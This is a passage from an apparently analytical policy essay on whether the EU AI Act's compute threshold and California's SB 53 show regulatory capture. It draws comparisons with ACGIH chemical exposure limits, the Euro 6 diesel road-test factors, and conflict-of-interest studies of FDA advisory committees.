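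Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported on 30 July that the Commission would brief member states at a meeting on 18 September about its plan to update the threshold. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Mistral had two models on Epoch AI's list, at an estimated 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and both would have been below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. No German developer was on the list, so Germany was presumably thinking of models its companies had yet to build.

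Experts as well as governments with companies to protect wanted a revision. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who led the *International AI Safety Report*, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. A safety researcher might want a revision so that the threshold tracks capability better, whether that means raising or lowering it. The Commission preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

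In February 2026 the Commission ranked its work on the Act for the year in an internal document. According to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026), it gave low priority to several measures, including the criteria for designating individual models as carrying systemic risk. It was unclear whether these measures would have to wait until after 2026. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), a summary of the same document, lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. The two choices are in tension, because postponing the designation criteria makes the compute threshold matter more.

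By 9 April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, added that tens of models were likely to pass the 10^25 threshold in the coming months, and that it reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier. This is consistent with the February list, since a review can be a priority and still leave the threshold unchanged.

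On 29 May the Parliament and the Council amended the Act themselves by adopting the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed deadlines for high-risk AI systems and added some prohibitions. The European Parliament's timeline for the *AI Act*, updated on 21 October, describes these amendments without mentioning a new threshold, and *Beyond Training* listed 10^25 as the threshold in force in September. There was no public sign of a delegated act by early December. If the Commission adopted one that month, the Parliament and the Council would normally have until March to object, so the 2023 threshold will have applied during the first months of enforcement.

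### The power that SB 53 lost

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust, by regulation, which developers the law covered, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the removal of this power among 13 changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology replaced that power.

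Another of the 13 changes directly raised a threshold, the revenue at which a company counts as a large frontier developer, from $100 million to $500 million. A company that had just passed $100 million and doubled its revenue every year would gain about two years and four months before the heavier duties applied. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

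The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it. But the developer Anthropic supported it, as did civil society, labour and AI safety groups. The committee did not record which opponents objected to the Attorney General's power, or on what grounds. They may have feared that a future Attorney General would widen the law, though the same power could also have narrowed it.

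The substitution gives opponents of a revision more chances to stop it. Under the draft, one office could have changed the definitions. The usual route now is for the department to recommend a change, a legislator to introduce a bill, both houses to pass it and the governor to sign it. If each of these four steps had a hypothetical 80% chance of success, the revision would get through about 41% of the time.

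### Whether either case is capture

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires a public-interest standard, a shift away from that standard, and deliberate action behind the shift. Neither case passes, though they fail different parts of the test.

The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which gives a usable standard for judging its compute threshold. The original GPT-4, trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, no longer meets that definition, yet the law would still presume that any model trained with that much compute does. There is a fair case, then, that the threshold has moved away from the law's purpose. But by this standard it now covers too much, which is the opposite of what France and Germany wanted. They are the only ones publicly recorded as deliberately pressing for a change, and so far they have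 failed. Someone who thinks the threshold should track a fixed level of danger would conclude that it has shifted in developers' favour, but would still have to show that a special interest had worked to prevent a reduction.

Another, more ordinary explanation is that a small office preparing to start enforcement in August may not have wanted to change the law's scope at the same time. To distinguish this from influence by inaction, a critic would need the Commission's reasons for its February ranking, any record of the September 2025 briefing, and the Commission's correspondence about the threshold with companies and governments. The number of models that developers have notified would also help. The Commission holds nearly all of this information.

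The evidence of deliberate action is much better in California, where a legislative committee recorded that the change was a response to opponents. This documents a lobbying success, but there is no evidence of harm yet. SB 53's definitions should track the frontier of AI development, and nobody can yet show that they have stopped doing so, because the department's first report isn't due until 1 January 2027. If the department recommended a change on good evidence, and the legislature ignored it for several years while the same groups lobbied against it, the case for capture would be fairly strong, particularly if opponents' letters and successive drafts of the bill showed who had proposed the substitution.

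### The case for elected decision-makers and stable thresholds

Someone could accept all of these facts and still approve of both outcomes. A threshold determines which companies bear the costs of a law and how much risk everyone else bears, and such choices arguably belong to legislators, whom voters can remove. This argument is weaker for SB 53, because Californians also elect their Attorney General. A better objection to the draft is that the Attorney General enforces SB 53 in court. Being able to both sue companies and decide which ones the law covers would give one official a great deal of power over them. A separate revising body, like the one in SB 1047, would have met that objection without sending every revision back to the legislature.

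Companies also need to plan. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer plans the infrastructure for a model 3 to 12 months before training, which takes another 2 to 6 months. The developer may therefore commit itself up to 18 months before the model is finished, and a threshold lowered in the meantime could impose duties it hadn't budgeted for. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) gives other legitimate reasons for a fixed threshold, such as sparing smaller companies and focusing enforcement on the most likely sources of systemic risk. It also argues that the Act should state thresholds set for these reasons separately from its criteria for systemic risk, because the present text implies that only the most advanced models can cause it. Separating them would make it easier to judge whether a threshold was out of date.

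Companies need notice of changes so they can plan, but that doesn't justify leaving a threshold unchanged indefinitely. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish non-binding ranges for future thresholds, based on how fast training compute is growing, so that developers know roughly what to expect. An unchanged threshold can also burden companies, because a growing developer whose next model passes 10^25 FLOP takes on the full duties even if nobody has recently considered whether models of that size still warrant them.

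An automatic formula would remove the advantage of delay. Erben and colleagues discuss one option, setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok-3 as the largest, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would exclude both of Mistral's models but still cover GPT-4.5, at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25. However, a developer could raise the threshold by announcing an enormous run or hold it down by keeping one secret, and the formula might miss improvements in training methods. A simpler remedy is to keep a fixed number but make the revising body decide by a set date whether to change it, so that it would have to defend keeping the old one. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require such a decision at least every two years.

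## Committees that write numerical limits and technical standards

A deadline for reviewing a threshold helps only if the revising body chooses a sensible number. Expert committees have set numerical limits for industry since the 1940s, and old minutes, re-analysed data and court judgments show how companies and governments influenced some of those limits.

### Workplace chemical limits

Despite its name, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is a private association of workplace health specialists with no formal tie to the US government. Since 1946 a committee of its volunteers has published threshold limit values, which are maximum concentrations of chemicals in workplace air. ACGIH defined them as levels at which it believed nearly all workers could work day after day without harm.

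The committee could only recommend limits, but governments gave them legal force. After Congress passed a workplace safety law in 1970, almost all of the committee's 1968 list, which covered about 400 chemicals, became binding federal limits. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Occupational Exposure Limits* (2011), New Brunswick, Canada, enforced the current edition of the list, so a private committee's vote could change what employers there had to do. Denmark used ACGIH's data, but about a quarter of its limits differed from ACGIH's and were nearly always lower.

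Companies owned most of the evidence on how chemicals affected workers. *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (Castleman and Ziem, 1988) explains that no federal agency regulated general industrial hazards before 1971, and state agencies had few staff and little equipment. University researchers relied on industry for grants and for their students' jobs. Herbert Stokinger, a government toxicologist who chaired the committee, tried to get companies to share data by announcing proposed changes in advance. In 1964 company data led to 9 of the 23 additions to the list, but five years later Stokinger still called the chemical industry's contribution "pathetic".

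In 1970 the committee gave companies a place at its meetings. V. K. Rowe, a toxicologist at Dow Chemical, became a liaison member, with a Dow colleague, Theodore Torkelson, as alternate. James Morgan of DuPont joined in 1972. ACGIH listed such members as consultants and said they did not officially vote, but they drafted limits for their employers' products. Castleman and Ziem (1994, *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*) used minutes and other records to count more than 40 Dow products assigned to Torkelson and 20 DuPont products assigned to Morgan and a colleague. Torkelson and Morgan also held two of the four seats on the subcommittee on carcinogens.

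The drafter had a lot of influence because the other members had little time to check the work. A meeting could cover 20 to 30 substances, the members were unpaid, and they never received all the supporting papers beforehand. In the late 1980s the committee's budget was $30,000 a year, most of which paid for travel and hotels.

### Limits based on unpublished company data

For a 1988 study, Castleman and Ziem read ACGIH's published justification for every chemical limit in its 1986 edition. They judged that unpublished company communications had been important for 104 limits, more than a sixth of the list, and were the only basis for 15 of them.

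Castleman and Ziem then tried to obtain the communications. New Jersey's health department had asked 17 companies for old documents or comments, and nine sent them. Some letters also survived in government files. But Castleman and Ziem found written copies of far less than half the material, and Stokinger told them that some of it had come by telephone.

The count depends on judgement, and Castleman and Ziem accept that other experts would produce slightly different lists. The unpublished data may be accurate, but outsiders can no longer check most of it, and some of what survived was poor. ACGIH justified its limit on zinc stearate, for example, by citing many years of use in the rubber industry without adverse effects, but the company named as the source said there had been no organized study of the workers. For another compound, ACGIH reported that none of six rats had died in a DuPont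 test but did not mention that all six had testicular atrophy. It is unclear whether DuPont had told the committee.

The history of vinyl chloride, which is used to make PVC plastic, is stronger evidence of influence because it shows companies objecting to a specific number. In 1965 the limit was 500 parts per million (ppm). A scientist at the oil company Esso recommended 50 ppm, largely because Torkelson's own animal tests had found effects at 100 ppm. The committee proposed the change, but in early 1966 Stokinger met 50 company representatives and heard that 50 ppm might be too low. Torkelson then suggested waiting for more experience, and the committee agreed to wait. Dow has since maintained that it adopted 50 ppm as its internal limit in 1961, but it knowingly exceeded that level.

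The committee lowered the limit to 200 ppm in 1971. In 1974 it emerged that workers had died of a rare liver cancer and that animals had developed similar tumours at 50 ppm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, set a limit of 1 ppm that year. The industry met it and was soon growing again.

Torkelson's tests had already been published when the committee made its 1966 decision, so it is fair to judge the decision by them, but not by cancer findings that came later. This case comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than either of the disputes over AI thresholds in Brussels and Sacramento. ACGIH had stated the purpose of its limits, the limit stayed far above the level that the best available tests supported, and the companies had argued against lowering it. The committee might have waited to lower it even if the companies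 had not objected.

Company data could also change a decision quickly. In January 1968 the committee announced that it was considering lower limits for two lead compounds used in petrol. On 1 April a DuPont employee reported that workers exposed to more than the existing limits had urinary lead levels not significantly above a high normal. The committee met over the next two days and decided to raise one limit by a third and double the other. The published justification didn't mention that the source worked for DuPont.

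Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official who left the committee in 1975, complained that company representatives often recommended limits much higher than the levels at which their own plants took action. A body revising an AI threshold could make the same comparison by asking developers at what compute level their internal precautions begin. If a developer wanted a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but already took extra precautions with models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the body would have good reason to ask why.

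### Did the limits follow health or existing practice?

Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, tested ACGIH's limits against the studies it cited. They looked for published studies that recorded both how much of a chemical people had breathed and how many had suffered ill effects. If the limits worked as ACGIH said, hardly anyone exposed at or below them should have been affected.

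| Finding | 1976 edition | 1986 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Substances with usable data | 70 | 29 |
| Groups of people studied | 158 | 72 |
| People affected at or below the limit | 17% | 14% |
| r² between exposure, as a multiple of the limit, and share affected | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| r² between the limit and the exposures in the cited studies | 0.26 | 0.61 |

In the table, r² is the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line relationship with the other. In the 1976 edition, how far an exposure was above or below the limit was almost no help in predicting how many people it would affect. The limits matched the exposures in the cited studies much better, and the typical limit was within a factor of two of the average exposure. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the limits probably reflected what the committee thought industry could achieve.

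The correlation with existing exposure is weaker evidence than it looks. A very poisonous chemical should have a low limit, and researchers will also study it at low concentrations, so limits and the exposures studied would rise and fall together even if the committee cared only about health. For the 1986 edition, Roach and Rappaport also looked only at exposures at or below the limit, which probably made the match look closer.

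The percentages also need careful interpretation. One study of the explosive tetryl supplied 1,182 of the 2,706 people in the 1976 figure, and only 4% of those 1,182 were affected. Without that study, the share affected rises from 17% to 27%. But many of the effects were mild, such as sore eyes or, in one experiment, a smell that volunteers couldn't stand.

Comparing the cited papers with the committee's conclusions gives more convincing evidence. For 21 of 28 substances, researchers had reported adverse effects below the limit that their work was supposed to justify. For example, the committee set the limit for chlorine dioxide at 0.1 ppm to prevent irritation and possible bronchitis, but one study it cited had found slight bronchitis in 7 of 12 workers exposed to less than that.

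Stokinger, the committee's chair, had been fairly open about its approach, writing in a 1968 paper that industrial experience could produce "realistic" limits and avoid "wasteful over-engineering". Considering cost when setting a limit is defensible, but workers who read that a limit protected nearly everyone couldn't tell that cost had affected it.

A committee revising an AI threshold could also end up following existing practice. That would suit SB 53, whose definitions should track the frontier, but not the FRONTIER Act, which aims at catastrophic risk. One or two AI thresholds are too few to repeat Roach and Rappaport's correlations, but a revising body could test models just below its threshold and count how many show dangerous capabilities. The threshold would be hard to defend if a share like 17% of those models did.

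### ACGIH's defence and its reforms

Stokinger replied to the critics that in more than 40 years no serious health effects had occurred where employers kept to the limits. Roach and Rappaport asked why, in that case, the committee had cut the limits for vinyl chloride from 500 ppm to 5 and for benzene from 100 to 10. Dennis Paustenbach, a toxicologist, defended the committee's members in a 1990 editorial, quoted in the online discussion *ACGIH* (Hamilton 1996). He pointed out that they had published more than 50 papers on their methods and invited criticism, and argued that their only purpose was to protect workers. That may well be true of most of them, but it doesn't explain why a Dow employee drafted the limits for Dow's products.

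ACGIH also objected to the way others used its numbers. In a note to users reproduced in OSHA's *Permissible Exposure Limits*, it warned that the values "are not fine lines between safe and dangerous concentrations". This was a fair warning to a trained hygienist, who could allow for the uncertainty, but an employer has to treat a legal limit as a line between what is allowed and what is not.

The early reforms disappointed the critics. In justifications published from 1991, ACGIH removed references to unpublished company communications and cited only published work. But Castleman and Ziem found that for 85% of the substances whose justifications it revised that year, nobody had reviewed the limit itself in the previous five years. The old limits stayed, and removing the references made it harder to see where they had come from.

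ACGIH's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2000) later required written disclosure of financial ties, though ACGIH keeps the forms confidential. By the time of ACGIH's *Operations Manual Threshold Limit Values (TLV®) for Chemical Substances Committee* (2020), employees of a chemical's major producers could no longer draft its limit, discuss the recommended value or vote on it, but could still discuss the science. The same restrictions applied to officials writing regulations for the chemical and academics whose research was central to the limit. Proposed limits had to stay open for comment for at least a year.

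The committee can still use data that outsiders can't see. Under the 2020 manual, it may base a limit on a company's detailed summary of unpublished studies if no other data exist, provided that it reviews the summary and justifies relying on it. Meetings are closed, and the drafter's identity is secret. Secrecy protects the drafter from lobbying, but it also keeps outsiders from noticing a conflict of interest that the committee has missed.

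Even after reform, some limits are hard to defend, and a committee can also err towards strictness. *The Scientific Basis for Occupational Exposure Limits for Hydrogen Sulphide* criticizes ACGIH for recommending much lower limits than two European committees did after reading largely the same studies, and finds no clear reasons for the difference in ACGIH's justification. At the lowest doses, those studies made 57 comparisons and found one statistically significant change. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about three.

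Despite its faults, the ACGIH committee did revise its limits. RACHEL's Environment and Health Weekly, an environmental advocacy newsletter, reported that the committee lowered 234 limits in the 20 years OSHA took to set 12 new ones. In 1989 OSHA tried to catch up by adopting ACGIH's 1987 values for about 350 substances, but industry groups challenged the rule and a court overturned it in 1992. A committee that is exposed to industry influence but meets every year may protect people better than an independent regulator that almost never acts, at least where the committee's early limits were very lax.

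The main lesson for AI is that committee members depend on whoever writes the first draft. An industry employee like Torkelson could not sit on the EU's Scientific Panel, but most of its members would depend on the few allowed to read developers' documents, much as ACGIH's volunteers depended on their drafters. Unlike ACGIH's committee, the panel can at least ask the Commission to legally require developers to provide data. It should also keep a written record of everything a developer tells it, including by telephone.

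### The European diesel tests

In 2007 the European Parliament and the Council set a limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre for new diesel cars, as part of the Euro 6 standard. Carmakers had to meet the limit only in a laboratory test, and many models emitted several times the limit on the road. The EU was already preparing a road test when American regulators revealed, in September 2015, that Volkswagen had fitted cars with software that recognized the laboratory test.

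On 28 October 2015 a technical committee of officials from the member states voted on how strict the road test should be. It approved two "conformity factors", numbers by which testers would multiply the legal limit.

| Conformity factor | Emissions allowed in the road test | New models from | All new cars from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 168 mg/km | September 2017 | September 2019 |
| 1.5 | 120 mg/km | January 2020 | January 2021 |

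The Commission had proposed lower factors but adopted the ones the committee wanted. The Parliament could veto the measure but not rewrite it, and a motion to veto it failed in February 2016 by 323 votes to 317.

Carmakers argued that a road test needs a margin because portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, and because traffic, weather and hills vary. The point about instruments is sound, since a car that emits exactly the limit of 80 mg/km might give a reading of 95 on a bad day, and it would be wrong to fail it. But the first factor allowed 88 mg/km above the limit, and measurement error was the reason for only 40 of that, the margin allowed by a factor of 1.5. The other 48 gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars.

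Even the allowance for error favoured the carmakers. Instruments can read too low as well as too high, so a car that emitted 130 mg/km would pass a 120 mg/km test if the instrument read 10 too low. A manufacturer with good instruments could also design cars to emit 110 mg/km, deliberately using most of the margin. The Commission cut the final factor to 1.43 in 2018, which suggests that the original allowance was larger than the instruments required.

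The public votes and numbers show that the committee allowed more pollution on the road than the 2007 limit did, but its reasons are less clear. Carmakers had lobbied for generous factors, but governments with large car industries also had reasons to protect jobs. Both governments and companies influenced the decision, and a ban on experts with industry ties wouldn't have prevented that, since the people voting were civil servants.

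Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the Commission in the EU's General Court, which ruled in their favour on 13 December 2018. The court held that only the Parliament and the Council could change the limit, because it was an essential part of the law, and that the Commission had in effect changed it by allowing higher emissions in the road test. The court annulled the factors but left them in force for up to a year so that the EU could replace them.

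Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. On 13 January 2022 the Court of Justice set the judgment aside, holding that the cities had no right to bring the case because the road-test rules didn't directly affect their legal powers, including their power to restrict traffic. It therefore never decided whether the Commission was entitled to set the factors.

The diesel case is the closest parallel to a technical body altering a limit set by legislators, but its legal argument does not fully apply here. Article 51 of the AI Act expressly allows the Commission to amend the 10^25 figure, so raising it openly would not be unlawful for the reason the General Court gave. A change in the counting rules would be closer to the diesel case. Suppose reinforcement learning made up half of a typical model's training compute, and the Commission let developers leave it out on the grounds that it was hard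 to measure. A developer could then use 2 × 10^25 FLOP and report 10^25, which would have the same effect as a conformity factor of 2.

The 2022 judgment also suggests that outsiders would find such a change hard to challenge. A developer fined by the Commission could go to court, while a city or a safety group would probably have to show that the counting rule directly affected its legal position. Courts are therefore more likely to hear complaints that a threshold is too strict than that it is too lax. Publishing the margin for measurement error separately from any transitional relief, with an end date for each, would at least let outsiders see how much of the change had a technical basis.

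### European AI standards and the code of practice

The committee JTC 21 writes AI standards for CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organizations. Its main task under the AI Act is to turn broad duties for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and human oversight, into technical requirements. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the duties it covers.

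In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, reported that more than half of JTC 21's roughly 140 members came from companies or consultancies. Civil society groups had a much smaller share. The count reflects who had the time and money to take part, since writing a standard takes years of meetings and companies can pay staff to attend. It doesn't show which clauses company staff changed, and a single "industry" total can exaggerate how united that side is, because a consultant may work for clients with quite different interests.

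CEN and CENELEC's procedures partly answer the criticism. Experts take part in a personal capacity or for a national delegation, and the national standards bodies, not the companies, cast the formal votes. But ACGIH's company consultants had no official vote either, and the national bodies depend on the same pool of volunteers for advice. By the time the national bodies vote, the committee has already settled most of the wording.

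The code of practice for general-purpose models was drafted differently. The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, and almost 1,000 participants could comment. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that developers had received privileged access through separate workshops with the chairs. The chairs had an ordinary reason to hold such meetings, since they needed to know whether developers could carry out the code's measures. Access alone doesn't show that the chairs favoured developers' requests. The complaint would be stronger if successive drafts included those requests after the workshops but left out equally well-supported objections from others.

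The Commission published the final code in July 2025. Most of the leading American developers signed it, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Under that chapter, each signatory sets some of its own thresholds, subject to the AI Office's supervision, by defining the capability levels at which it would treat a risk as unacceptable.

The EU postponed its high-risk rules in the Digital Omnibus of 2026, and one reason it gave was that the standards for them were late. A standards committee can therefore affect when a law applies as well as what it requires, even if its work is late only because it is difficult.

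JTC 21 and the chairs of the code could not change the 10^25 FLOP figure, but their work can affect thresholds indirectly, through the methods for testing a model or counting its compute. If the Commission ever handed the counting method to a standards committee, that committee would control part of the threshold. Having the AI Office approve each new version of the method would be safer than accepting whatever edition is current, as New Brunswick does.

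### Balance of membership as a safeguard

Both ACGIH and the critics of JTC 21 treat balanced membership as a protection against industry influence. ACGIH's rules require a simple majority of members from universities or government, and its policy is usually to add members when a committee looks unbalanced. If 5 of a committee's 12 members work for companies, adding three academics cuts the companies' share from 42% to 33%. This helps in a close vote, but a company employee may still draft the proposal and supply the data.

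Job titles can also make a committee look more balanced than it is. In the 1980s some members of ACGIH's committee earned much of their income from consulting for industry, but its booklet listed only their universities. Castleman and Ziem report that a lone dissenter could do little against opponents with far better technical resources. Hector Blejer, a specialist from the government's workplace health institute, resigned in 1980 after ten years on the committee, complaining of growing industry bias. The committee occasionally offered a seat to a trade union, which had to choose between spending scarce staff time on arguments it would probably lose and having no say.

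For an AI threshold, balance would therefore need to apply to who drafts the text as well as who sits on the panel. A panel could assign each draft to two authors who start from different positions, and give them the same access to the data and pay for the same number of days. The theory of opposed experts supports this, provided that both know the facts. It would cost more than adding three members to the panel, and the two authors might fail to agree. If so, the panel could publish both numbers and let the Commission or the legislature choose between them and explain its choice.

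Castleman and Ziem would give the people exposed to a hazard a substantial part in setting the limit, because how much risk they should bear is partly a political choice. This is harder to arrange for AI. Workers at a chemical plant can elect a representative, but a dangerous model could harm almost anyone, and no single group can speak for everyone at risk. Elected legislators are the nearest equivalent, which is a reason to have them state the threshold's purpose before experts choose the number.

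## Whether experts with industry ties decide differently

Company employees on ACGIH's committee drafted limits for their own employers' products, but a committee without industry experts might have known too little to do better. People who defend such appointments usually argue in four steps:

1. The people with the most current knowledge tend to have ties to the companies concerned.
2. Excluding them makes a committee less competent.
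3. A less competent committee does more harm through its mistakes than a committee with ties does through its bias.
4. Public bodies should therefore manage ties instead of banning them.

US drug regulation provides the best evidence on this argument. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults committees of outside experts on about half of the drugs it reviews, according to the Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013). The members vote, and the FDA makes the final decision. Some members have financial ties, such as consulting or lecture fees, research grants or shares, to the sponsor (the company seeking approval) or to its competitors. The FDA can grant a waiver that lets a member with such a conflict take part.

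### Whether the best experts have ties

*Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007), a study for the FDA, scored 124 committee members from 0 to 1 on their experience, publications and citations. The 32 members with conflict-of-interest waivers averaged 0.40 and the other 92 averaged 0.31. All else equal, a member without a waiver would need about 260 more publications, or nearly 14 more years of experience, to close the gap. But the two groups overlapped a good deal, and the highest scorer had no waiver. The scores also measured general standing, which may be a poor guide to how much someone knows about a particular drug.

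Ackerley and colleagues then looked for people who could replace 17 members who had waivers. In about 88 hours they found 70 candidates, whose average score was 0.54 on a slightly different version of the index. Thirty of the 70 had stated in published papers that they had no conflicts, enough to fill the seats in every field except pharmacology.

Published statements about conflicts are unreliable, because three of the 17 members known to need waivers had stated that they had no conflicts. If candidates with ties were as likely as those members to deny having conflicts, and every candidate without ties said so, only about 21 of the 70 would have had no ties. Nobody asked the candidates whether they would serve. Ackerley and colleagues judged the prospect of a conflict-free committee "speculative".

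The FDA has since granted very few waivers. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, examined 17 meetings on opioids between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA invited about 29 members to each, recused members 15 times and granted one waiver. It could evidently fill these committees, though the figures don't measure how expert the members were. The FDA may also have made its earlier search harder than necessary by relying heavily on word of mouth. GAO suggested in 2008 that wider outreach might have found more candidates.

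Experts without industry ties are probably scarcer in AI than in medicine. A drug's sponsor has to give the FDA its trial results, so a cardiologist with no ties can assess much of the evidence. But an AI researcher who has never worked with a developer may not know how developers train their newest models, and general expertise can't make up for that.

### How committee members with ties voted

Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied 221 meetings of 16 FDA drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings, and more than half of the members did at 22%. Members recused themselves in about 1% of their appearances.

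Seventy-six meetings had a usable yes-or-no vote on a drug. Excluding voters with conflicts of interest would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have changed any outcome. That offers only limited reassurance, because 34 of the 76 votes were unanimous, and excluding some of the voters can't reverse a unanimous vote.

Members with any conflict were 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug (95% confidence interval 3% to 17%). Members with ties to competitors accounted for this result, even though approving the drug would usually hurt those competitors. The FDA concluded that members tend to vote against their financial interests. Lurie and colleagues suggested instead that having a tie to any drug company might be associated with a favourable attitude towards the industry, which would be closer to cultural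 capture than to a paid vote. They had only 11 usable meetings for studying ties to the drug's sponsor, too few to draw a conclusion.

Ties can matter much more in a close vote. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, held after the study period, members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. If the members with conflicts had not voted, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

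*Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) extended the analysis to early 2008 and added committees on medical devices and biological products. The Searle institute compiled a separate set of votes on drugs and biological products.

| Study | Sample | Support for the product among members with ties | Outcomes that would change without them |
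|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues (2006) | 76 meetings, 2001–2004 | 1.10 times as likely as other members | None |
| Ackerley and colleagues (2009) | 172 meetings, 2001–2008 | 1.07 times as likely, a difference that could be chance | 7 of the 139 meetings with a conflict |
| Searle Civil Justice Institute (2013) | 5,719 votes on 416 products, 1997–2012 | 64.2% of experts with ties against 62.6% of those without, which could also be chance | 5 |

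Most of the changes in outcome in the two later studies would have been to or from a tie. Only one recommendation in each study would have reversed outright, and the one in the Searle study would have gone from rejection to approval.

The studies' conclusions differ more than their estimates. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for fuller disclosure. The 2006 article argues that nobody would tolerate such bias in a jury. The Searle institute found no significant bias. Zuckerman's *FDA Panels* reports that the institute's overseers included senior lawyers at Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, and that a former chief executive of the drug company G.D. Searle funded it.

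### Ties to one company and ties to several

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), the largest of these studies, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. It separated members with ties only to the sponsor from members who also had ties to its competitors. For members with ties only to the sponsor, the odds of a vote in its favour (the chance of a yes vote divided by the chance of a no vote) were 1.49 times those for members without ties. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high as for members without ties. If members without ties voted yes 60% of the time, the rates for these two groups would be about 69% and 88%.

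Members with ties to both sides had an odds ratio of 1.16, which was not statistically significant. Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, a press release about the study, adds that members with lecture fees from both sides were less likely than members without ties to support the sponsor. The study doesn't establish that ties to several companies cancel out, because the plausible range for members with ties to both sides, calculated from the published p-values, is about 0.8 to 1.75, which includes 1.49.

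Ties to several AI developers would be even less likely to cancel out than ties to several drug companies. Approving a drug usually helps one company at another's expense, whereas raising a threshold helps every developer that it frees from duties. Each grant from such a developer therefore gives an expert another reason to support an increase.

None of these studies could assign ties at random. A company may invite people onto its advisory board because they already think well of its drug, in which case they would have voted for it anyway. The FDA's screening may also have removed the members most likely to be biased, which would make ties look less harmful than they are. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a review of 18 studies, found mixed evidence that members' conflicts affect votes. The evidence was much more consistent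 for members of the public who speak at meetings. The odds of favourable testimony were 3.0 to 6.1 times as high for speakers with financial ties as for those without.

People in seats meant for the public can have industry ties too. In the Searle institute's data, patient representatives with conflicts voted for approval 85.7% of the time and those without 68.2% of the time, though the difference could be due to chance. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the FDA has paid less attention to these members than to its scientists. An AI panel with a civil society seat would need to ask whether that member's organization gets money from a developer or from a donor with firm views on AI risk.

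### Payments after the vote

Declared ties don't include money that experts receive later. In a 2018 investigation for *Science*, the reporter Charles Piller traced payments to 107 doctors who had voted on 28 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014. Forty of them later received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the drugs' makers or competing companies. Of these, 26 received more than $100,000 and seven more than $1 million. Around the time they served, 11 of the 17 who received the most had also reported support from competitors in journal articles, and five of those 11 had reported support from the makers too. The FDA had not publicly noted any of these ties.

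The payments don't show that anyone sold a vote. Companies may pay leading specialists regardless of how they voted, and much of the money was for research, some of it paid to the doctors' institutions. The investigation did not compare later payments to members who voted for and against the same drug, which would have been a stronger test. One of the top earners, a cardiologist, told *Science* that experience was better than "a bunch of unconflicted high school students", but agreed that hope of future rewards could bias people.

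Undisclosed ties are a more direct problem for the studies of voting. If researchers count members with hidden ties as having none, the votes of members with and without ties look more alike than they are.

### Whether lost competence costs more than bias

In 2007 Congress capped the number of FDA committee members with conflicts. It removed the caps in 2012, which the drug industry had made a top priority, according to Medical Xpress (2013). Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that after a law effectively excluded members with conflicts, average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose. This is the best evidence that exclusion can lower competence, and it suggests that exclusion doesn't always make a committee stricter. But the study compares periods in which other things may also have changed, and a rise in votes for approval doesn't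 necessarily mean that members voted less well.

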